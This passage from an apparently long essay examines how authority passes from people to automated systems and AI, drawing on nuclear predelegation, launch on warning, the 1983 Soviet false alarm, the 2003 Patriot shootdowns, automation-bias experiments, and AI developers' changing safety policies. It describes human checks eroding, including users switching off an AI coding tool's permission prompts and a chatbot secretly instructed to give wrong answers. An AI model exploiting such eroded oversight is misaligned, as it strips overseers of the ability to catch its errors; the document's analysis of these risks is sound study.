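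Eisenhower tried to keep the delegation narrow. He spent more than a year tightening the wording, and objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and had a senior defence official meet them to make sure they all understood the text the same way. The resulting waiver was written before the emergency and had named recipients, stated conditions and an end, which is more than many emergency powers have. But the public could not judge the arrangement, because it stayed secret until the early 1980s. The National Security Archive published the first documentary proof in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

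The documents show that Eisenhower delegated the authority and roughly when commanders could use it, but not how far down the chain it went. The whole section on operational limits is still secret in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which contains the instructions for the bomber and missile force. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson seem to have continued the arrangement. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for RAND around 1960, later wrote that the commander in the Pacific regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day and had passed similar authority to his own subordinates. If he was right, poor radio reception had led the commander to pass the authority further down than Eisenhower wanted.

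### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. The president still gives the order but has to rely on sensors and computers to tell whether an attack is happening, so in Kokotajlo's terms the president has handed off trust but not the decision.

Many American officials disliked the idea of launching on warning. A witness recalled that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, furiously told a general that the country would never do so while he held the job. Under Richard Nixon, a White House analyst noted that half of the initial reports from one kind of radar were false. A 1978 Pentagon study concluded that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but that policy should not require such a quick decision.

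Launch on warning nevertheless entered the American war plan on 1 October 1979, when planners feared that Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy Minutemen in their silos. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran official, had called it "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but thought the United States could be forced into it if its missiles even seemed vulnerable. On 9 November, less than six weeks after the change, computers at the North American air defence command falsely showed a large Soviet attack because somebody had let data from a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and dismissed the warning.

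Pentagon officials had described the rapid-launch option as an interim measure, but in the 1980s planners extended it from Minuteman missiles to bombers and submarines. George W. Bush criticised the high alert when he was a candidate, and Barack Obama called for less reliance on rapid launch, but neither changed the posture as president. This looks like the ratchet effect, although the National Security Archive suggests that both men may simply have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

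The option may well not have worked. The 1981 report rated the chance of carrying it out in the submarine scenario as "extremely low". Supporters mostly valued the uncertainty it created, since Soviet planners could not count on finding the American missiles still in their silos. Creating that uncertainty did not require anyone to launch, but it required crews who could launch within minutes, and who could therefore launch in response to a false alarm.

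Ronald Reagan's nuclear directive usefully distinguished actions that could be reversed from those that could not. Under the directive, bombers had to be ready to take off on warning, because the president could call them back, but the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an irrevocable way. An energy ministry could similarly let its AI reroute power at once but require an official's signature before the AI drains a reservoir.

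### What is known about Perimeter

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how Perimeter, a Soviet command system better known as the Dead Hand, could transmit a launch order after the country's leaders were dead. In peacetime the Soviet launch network physically could not carry out a launch order. If leaders suspected an attack, they could send a preliminary command, which connected the network without firing anything. A reserve command post could then order a launch if nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone. Perimeter's special rockets would transmit the order directly to the silos. The nickname reflects a common belief that Perimeter would instead launch Russia's missiles automatically if the leaders were dead.

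Soviet officials discussed an automatic version in the 1980s, which they would have switched on during a dangerous period after which they would have told the Americans. According to documents Podvig cites, the idea lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated this way. How much freedom the officers in the reserve post had is unknown. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* relays a magazine story based on an interview with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel. Podvig also relies on a book by Yarynich for much of the launch procedure, so the two accounts are less independent than they may look.

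Yarynich argued that Perimeter made hasty decisions less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to find out whether an alarm was real. If he was right, delegating authority in advance took pressure off Soviet leaders. But this worked only because the reserve post had to wait for actual explosions. A system that acted on a warning alone would have given them another reason to worry about false alarms.

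### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but could not see any launch in the satellite's images. Petrov reported a false alarm. A commission later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

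Petrov used knowledge the computer did not have. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and he knew that the satellite system was new and made mistakes. He also thought a real attack would involve far more than a handful of missiles. This last reason would have been hard to write into the software, because nobody had planned for an attack too small to be believable.

Podvig thinks the popular account, in which Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. The alarm had probably already reached the General Staff automatically, as others had before it, and officers there would probably have recognised it as false. Even if they had believed it, they would at most have sent the preliminary command at that point. Soviet procedure still required confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions. Petrov's judgement mattered, but the system left time for other checks.

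Petrov's system was unreliable enough to keep him suspicious, and some arithmetic supports his scepticism. Nixon's analyst expected a new American warning satellite to produce about one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack was 1 percent a year, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. If the system produced a tenth as many false alarms, about 91 of every 100 alarms would still be false, but its operators would see one only about every nine years and would have little practice in doubting alarms.

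In the mid-1970s, a fault sent a combat alert to about thirty Soviet missile command centres, and all but one ignored it. In 1978, a commander showing a radar station to a visiting official ran a training program that simulated a missile attack from China. He had not told his superiors, and the alarm reached the General Staff before an army command centre cancelled it.

The historical record of cases like these is uneven. Podvig found almost no Soviet documents about accidents and had to rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. A dismissed alarm may leave only a line in a logbook, and good stories can become exaggerated. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Podvig thinks this probably did not happen, and that aides may have demonstrated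 the briefcase to him a day later. More fundamentally, a record of alarms that ended well cannot show how safe the procedures were, because few historians might have survived to study a false alarm that started a nuclear war. Historians are also less likely to hear about cases in which a machine was right and a person wrongly overruled it.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system with two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes closely resemble stages 2 and 3 in the invented country.

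*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot missile system for over 35 years, describes how the Army's use of the system's automatic mode changed. Engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much easier to make. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

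In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched on Patriot's automatic mode to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. The Army considered the results a triumph, although outside scientists argued that Patriot had often missed. The automatic mode then became normal practice, while the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley warned about the danger in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not act on the warning. Crisis pressure had moved Patriot to the next stage, and performance pressure, based on a disputed record, kept it there.

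On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that there were several causes, including the failure of the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its course changed.

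The summary also describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which seems to mean that it was working alone, since FlightGlobal (2004) connected the term with the battery's communications equipment. The crew still made the decision to fire.

As an improvised check, commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false missile on the screens. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an attack, but had either forgotten or never known that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. A launcher fired at the false missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing its pilot.

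A review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main failings. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft worked very poorly, air-defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's way of operating did not suit the war. Patriot ran largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust the software. That made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles among 41,000 friendly flights. If it had mistaken only one flight in ten thousand for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control.

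The same review called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It had engaged all nine missiles, hit at least eight, and prevented any damage or deaths from them. Yet by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's count, friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of its engagements. A board that looked only at the nine missiles would have promoted Patriot and missed the engagements of friendly aircraft that were grounds for restricting it. The Army's training had also favoured missiles. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quoted a briefing which stated that officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles while some of their skills in tracking other aircraft deteriorated.

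Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Such a crew's approval at stage 2 becomes a formality, and so does its veto at stage 3. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system, but Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen training much and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

### The break-in period

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND argued in 2018 that the riskiest time may come just after AI provides a new military capability, such as finding hidden missiles or advising leaders on escalation. During what they called the break-in period, the system still makes many errors, its users have not learned its limits, and rivals may misunderstand what it can do. Geist and Lohn expected the danger to fall as the technology improved, and thought a mature system might eventually make fewer mistakes than people.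 Their argument is informed judgement based partly on workshops with experts, not a measured pattern.

The false alarm of 1983 fits their argument well, because the Soviet military had formally accepted the satellite system only nine months earlier. Patriot fits less well, since its automatic mode had been in regular use for twelve years. But its crews had hardly ever fired in combat during those years, so the Army had learned little about the system's mistakes. It seems better to measure the break-in period by relevant experience than by time in service.

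Rivalry makes this period more dangerous because a new capability is most valuable before the other side has it. Geist and Lohn expected that in peacetime, developers might keep improving a system after it was first good enough to use. A government in a race has reason to deploy the system as soon as it is usable. It would then rely on the system most heavily at the start, when it knew the least about it.

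### Rivals that kept or restored human checks

The Soviet Union resisted race pressure in the late 1960s, when it considered launch on warning but chose to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. Podvig explains that its leaders did not think American missiles were accurate enough to destroy their whole force. According to an estimate in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Partly because of geography, Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough to give leaders several minutes to decide, so launching on warning would have been extremely risky. Since there was no realistic way to act fast enough, Soviet planners focused on being able to retaliate after a slower decision.

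McNamara took a similar view and reportedly said he would rather build 10,000 Minutemen than launch on warning. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe because he worried that someone might use one without permission. His reason differed from the Soviet one in that he feared his own side's mistakes enough to accept some delay.

In 2003, after Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. Army crews operated the batteries, but the Air Force controlled the air campaign and was responsible for the safety of its aircraft, so it had much to lose from another mistake. Restoring this check also turned out to do little harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the batteries. If the missiles had kept coming, waiting for approval would often have taken too long, and commanders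 might soon have dropped the rule.

In each of these cases, waiting looked acceptable or a mistake looked worse than a delay, but that can change. In 2020 and 2024, Russia published versions of its nuclear doctrine that allow it to respond to reliable data about an incoming attack before anything has exploded. Podvig is not sure whether Russia's procedures have changed too, since the wording may mainly be meant to make an attacker uncertain.

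### Policy in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, allows autonomous weapons if their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. The directive also exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or massed attacks. These systems do work similar to Patriot's, so senior review can be lightest where operators have the least time for judgement.

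In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy for the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the department to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid deployment, and created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute.

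In terms of the waiting formula, Hegseth is in effect claiming that w is larger than λpH, so even one month of trial is too long. He may well be right about software that drafts routine paperwork, but his sentence also covers weapons, and H differs enormously between the two. The directive still applied to weapons when he issued the strategy. The 30-day target could also mean that no model stays in place long enough to complete a probation.

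Official statements are firmer on nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of that decision. A month later, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a presidential nuclear order. None of these statements came with inspections. They also set no minimum time for a president to think, so a president with three minutes to accept an AI's assessment would still formally be in control.

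After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Such talks do not limit either country's weapons, but an incident channel could let one government ask whether an apparent attack was the other's AI malfunctioning. The answer is useful only if it reaches the people on duty. In 1995, Norway gave advance notice of a rocket launch, but the notice apparently never reached the Russian radar operators who raised the alarm.

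## Experiments on trust and risk-taking

Petrov doubted his computer, while the Patriot crews mostly trusted theirs. Nobody can rerun those events with a different officer or a slower alarm, but experimenters can change one condition at a time and watch what people do. Most participants are students or paid volunteers with little at stake, so the results are better evidence of what people tend to do than of how often an official would make a particular mistake.

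### The robot in the smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly. Each of 26 volunteers first followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room, and half of them saw it guide them poorly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the robot entering the wrong room and circling twice, steered by a hidden researcher. While each volunteer sat behind a closed door, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed away from the marked doorway the volunteer had used to come in and towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, and all 26 volunteers followed its directions.

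Sixteen more people took part in follow-up studies. Some followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it was broken. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most still did not leave by the safe route they knew.

Only thirteen people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. All thirteen followed it, but by the arithmetic used earlier for vaccine trials, that result is compatible with about a fifth of people refusing. The experiment also had no group that met the same robot without an alarm, so it cannot show that the emergency caused the trust. The researchers suspected that time pressure had turned the robot into an authority figure, because people in their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some more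 ordinary explanations. The volunteers may have guessed that they were safe, followed out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it.

According to the researchers, only a mistake during the emergency itself persuaded people not to follow the robot. If officials behave the same way, an AI's poor record at stage 1 might not stop them from following it once an earthquake has started.

Explanations can also increase trust. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if the robot explained itself. This is useful when the robot is right, but a capable AI could probably also produce a convincing explanation for a bad plan.

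### Why people sometimes reject a better adviser

Other experiments found that people trusted algorithms too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well business students had done, using information from their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make similar predictions. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model or on human judgement. The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it, and so seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Many rejected it even after seeing it outperform them.

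Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the reverse in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their guess. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Weight is how far someone moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who guesses 70 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 74 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. National security professionals, however, discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result.

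These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm fail, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not watched the model chose it too. People seem to start with considerable trust in an algorithm and lose it quickly after seeing it make mistakes. They also prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's more readily than to their own. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) likewise reports that users could lose much of their trust in a robot after one mistake. The fire experiment doesn't fit this pattern well, perhaps because the robot made its earlier mistakes in a different task.

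In a staged handover, trust may therefore depend on which errors officials can see. One televised blackout could end support for an AI that was still doing better than the human dispatchers. Officials could also trust an AI too much if its faults were rare or hidden. Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. So being allowed to amend a few plans might reassure an official at stage 2 without giving her much control.

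### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, from features such as its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

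People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with moderate knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little familiarity become overconfident about AI, while those with more learn its limits. The drop among the most knowledgeable is less certain because few participants had much expertise, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

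Changing an answer may have been reasonable. The average participant got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept help from a supposedly well-tested system.

The study also gives some evidence about hurry. In the harder rounds, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after advice from an AI, and about 4 points more often after advice from a human. Pressure seems to have made them rely more on both kinds of adviser. But the harder rounds combined tighter time limits with less visible aircraft and always came last, so the effect of the time limit alone is unknown.

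In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). When the aircraft was visible enough to check and the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent, after adjustment for other differences. Cadets also gave more weight to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

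This is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason. The cadets were volunteers who received course credit, and they answered three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also much more accurate during practice, at 77 percent against 52 percent for the public. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. They say they included only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but they counted 1,592 trials for the public, close to the number expected if they had included every easier round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560). If they did, the count includes people who already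 agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

Ignoring a machine when it is right can still be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew disregarded correct information from their combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in a similar task. Participants had to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images, then decide whether to fire. When a robot disagreed with them, they usually reversed their decision, although its disagreements were random. The gap between this result and the 25 percent in Horowitz and Kahn's study is smaller than it looks, because the 25 percent includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant.

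### Language models and hurried reasoning

Newer experiments let people converse with the adviser. In early 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School reported three experiments in which 1,372 people solved short reasoning puzzles, some with a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give wrong answers to some of the puzzles. People who had the chatbot consulted it on more than half of them. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong.

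A time limit lowered scores overall. An accurate chatbot made up for some of that loss, but a faulty one lowered scores whether or not people were in a hurry. Immediate feedback and payment for correct answers improved performance but did not eliminate the faulty chatbot's effect. The puzzles have tempting wrong answers, and the chatbot was wrong far more often than a good current model would be. The finding is therefore better evidence of how people treat a wrong answer than of how often they would receive one.

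A person who delegates a task to a machine can avoid specifying exactly what it should do. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. A minister who orders an AI to prevent blackouts "whatever it takes" could similarly avoid deciding which rules it may break.

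### When following the machine is reasonable

Deferring to a better judge is often sensible. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the track-record argument that if an adviser reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own opinion will usually make the result worse.

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 percent of the time and an official 80 percent of the time, with unrelated errors. They will disagree on 23 percent of questions, and the AI will be right in about five out of six disagreements. If the official overrules the AI in half of them at random, accuracy falls from 95 to 87.5 percent. Overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the official can recognise the cases in which it is likely to be wrong.

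Lange rejects complete deference partly because an AI's success can lead people to assume that it has already considered everything they know. He argues that people should treat the AI's answer as strong evidence but hold back when the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable, when the AI makes recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have relevant evidence that the AI probably lacks. Petrov was in the last situation. A board deciding whether to promote an AI is usually in the first, because the AI has no record yet at the next stage.

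But success may also weaken the attention people need to spot such cases. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An AI that performs very well at stage 2 could therefore make its supervisors worse at the checking that stage 2 requires.

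### Racing in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) used an online game to study race pressure and analysed the choices of 338 players. Each player ran a company racing against one other. In every round, the safe choice moved a company forward one step, and the unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company in front at the end won 100 points.

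A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who had always chosen the unsafe option, and proportionally lower for a player who had chosen it less often. The table shows the average earnings these rules imply for a nine-round race in which each player makes the same choice every round.

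| Maximum risk | Both safe | You unsafe, rival safe | You safe, rival unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the risk is 60 or 90 percent, a player does better by playing safe if the rival always does. But always playing safe earns the least against a rival who is always unsafe, so each player's best choice depends heavily on what the other does.

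The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and those who favored risk in a separate test were not noticeably more reckless in the race. The findings about rivalry are less certain because they come from later, exploratory analysis.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who was level with the rival, had just played safe and would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing the unsafe option, that chance was about 65 percent if the rival had played unsafe in the previous round. If the player was instead one step behind and both had just played safe, it was about 57 percent. The link with being behind was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's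 first move. When players had just chosen the unsafe option themselves, this link disappeared or slightly reversed.

The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to take risks. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so someone certain to lose could collect the higher payments for unsafe choices at no risk. But if a country skips stages, an unfit AI can damage its power grid whether or not the country is ahead. The game also left out harm to others, which causes much of the danger in the formal race models.

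Contests with higher stakes give some support to the idea that competitors who fall behind take desperate risks. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) studied professional weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those far behind took less. This resembles Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a trailing state gambles only if it has a reasonable chance of winning. But a weightlifter decides alone and within minutes, whereas a government has advisers, a legislature and usually more time.

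### What experienced users approve

Ordinary use of AI gives some evidence about performance pressure outside the laboratory. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, normally asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command, but users can turn these requests off. In February 2026 the company reported that new users let the tool act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it several hundred times did so in over 40 percent.

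Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Many seem to have switched from approving each action in advance to watching for trouble, in effect moving themselves from stage 2 to stage 3. They may have learned when the tool needs watching. But people who found it unreliable probably stopped using it, so the remaining users would look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

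Anthropic also reported that users approve about 93 percent of the permission requests they see. This rate alone doesn't show how many users read what they approve, and the same is true of the officials' signatures at stage 2. Programmers can usually undo a bad change, so their habits may not carry over to officials who approve power cuts.

### How the shuttle's warnings became normal

An institution such as a ministry can give in to pressures that sway a lone volunteer, even though it has procedures, specialists and people whose job is to object, which might help it resist. The best-known example is NASA's launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing seven astronauts, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal.

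Engineers had seen damage to these rings as early as 1981. The design did not allow for any, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from her study of this disaster. Each uneventful flight lowered the standard for the next, and in her account nobody had to break the rules knowingly. The managers who approved the launch believed it was safe. The FDA's approvals of Sarepta's drugs may be another example of the normalisation of deviance.

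The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in such cold weather and were overruled. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so that the engineers had to show the flight was unsafe rather than someone having to show it was safe.

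The 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s last launch were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. That many flights without a disaster is compatible with a risk of up to about 12 percent per flight. NASA managers had put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, and the programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Damage to the O-rings that sealed the booster joints was better evidence of the risk than the safe landings. The presidential commission found ring damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 17°C or below, but on only three of twenty warmer ones. The air temperature at *Challenger*'s last launch was about 2°C.

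Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in 2008 that people often treat near misses as reassurance. In a simulated Mars mission, participants who learned that earlier missions had narrowly escaped damage took more risk than those without this information. A board that reviews an AI could make the same mistake. A year without a serious failure should somewhat reduce its estimate of the danger, and a lower estimate justifies a shorter trial. But if officials had to stop the system three times that year from cutting off a hospital, those near misses are warnings about what it might do if they couldn't veto its actions.

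Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same process. Competition rewards speed, and each release without a disaster makes the next one look safer. Warnings can fail to pass between departments, and the companies largely write and enforce their own safety rules. The paper also draws on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX. At Three Mile Island, operators were used to handling small faults informally, so the faults did not prompt a wider investigation.

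Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the three cases, which all ended in disaster, cannot show how often organisations relax a standard without harm. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar behaviour in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and railways. The review makes it unlikely that NASA was unusual, but researchers tend to look for this process where they expect to find it. Barkett and colleagues present no new data from inside AI companies, and they accept that these companies discuss such risks far more openly than NASA did.

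Barkett and colleagues advise requiring positive evidence of safety before each stage of deployment, and giving the power to halt to people who do not answer to those in charge of the launch. If a system instead advances unless somebody proves that it is dangerous, anyone who wants to wait is in the position of the Thiokol engineers. On paper, the invented statute requires this evidence, but after two promotions on schedule, ministers might treat the date of the third as a promise and expect the board to justify any delay.

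Relaxing a standard can also be reasonable, since some rules turn out to be stricter than necessary. Barkett and colleagues propose checking what prompted each change in a company's safety policy. Changes that follow new safety findings suggest the company is learning, while a tendency to loosen rules after a competitor's launch suggests normalisation.

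## How AI developers' safety conditions held up under competition

AI companies have published safety policies since 2023, so anyone can look at what prompted each change to them, roughly as Barkett and colleagues suggest. Under most of these policies, a company will not go on without a specific safeguard if a model has a specific capability. For example, if a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company might need security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set.

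These conditions are the closest existing example of stage rules for AI. Each one sets out in advance what must be true before a company can proceed, and companies have had to apply them while rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. But they govern whether a company may train or release a model, while the statute in the invented country governs whether a ministry may give that model public authority, such as the power to cut off a district's electricity. A model could therefore meet every condition its developer set and still be unfit to act without a veto.

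The developers' policies also place stricter requirements on a model that performs well at dangerous tasks, whereas a staged handover gives more authority to an AI that performs well. The company writes the rule, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed, even though it loses revenue if the model fails. The invented statute gives those jobs to an independent board and parliament. Governments still have a stake in the developers' conditions, because a ministry that buys an AI from one of a few suppliers also gets any safety problems its supplier decided to overlook.

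### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels, each with its own security and deployment measures. It took the idea of levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale, meaning to train more powerful models, outstripped its ability to comply with the relevant level's measures.

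From the start, a footnote to Anthropic's promise allowed the company to loosen it substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception that was easier to meet. It might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic's reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

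The policy did impose real requirements. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the policy's third level of protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. But as Ryan Greenblatt pointed out, the company had weakened the security standard for that level about a week earlier. The standard no longer covered theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by employees who already had some access to the systems that process them. Like the half-hour rule for power cuts in the invented country, this change may have been a reasonable correction, but its timing raises suspicion.

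Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new policy separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

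Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company had other reasons too. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had regulated less than it had hoped, and no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone.

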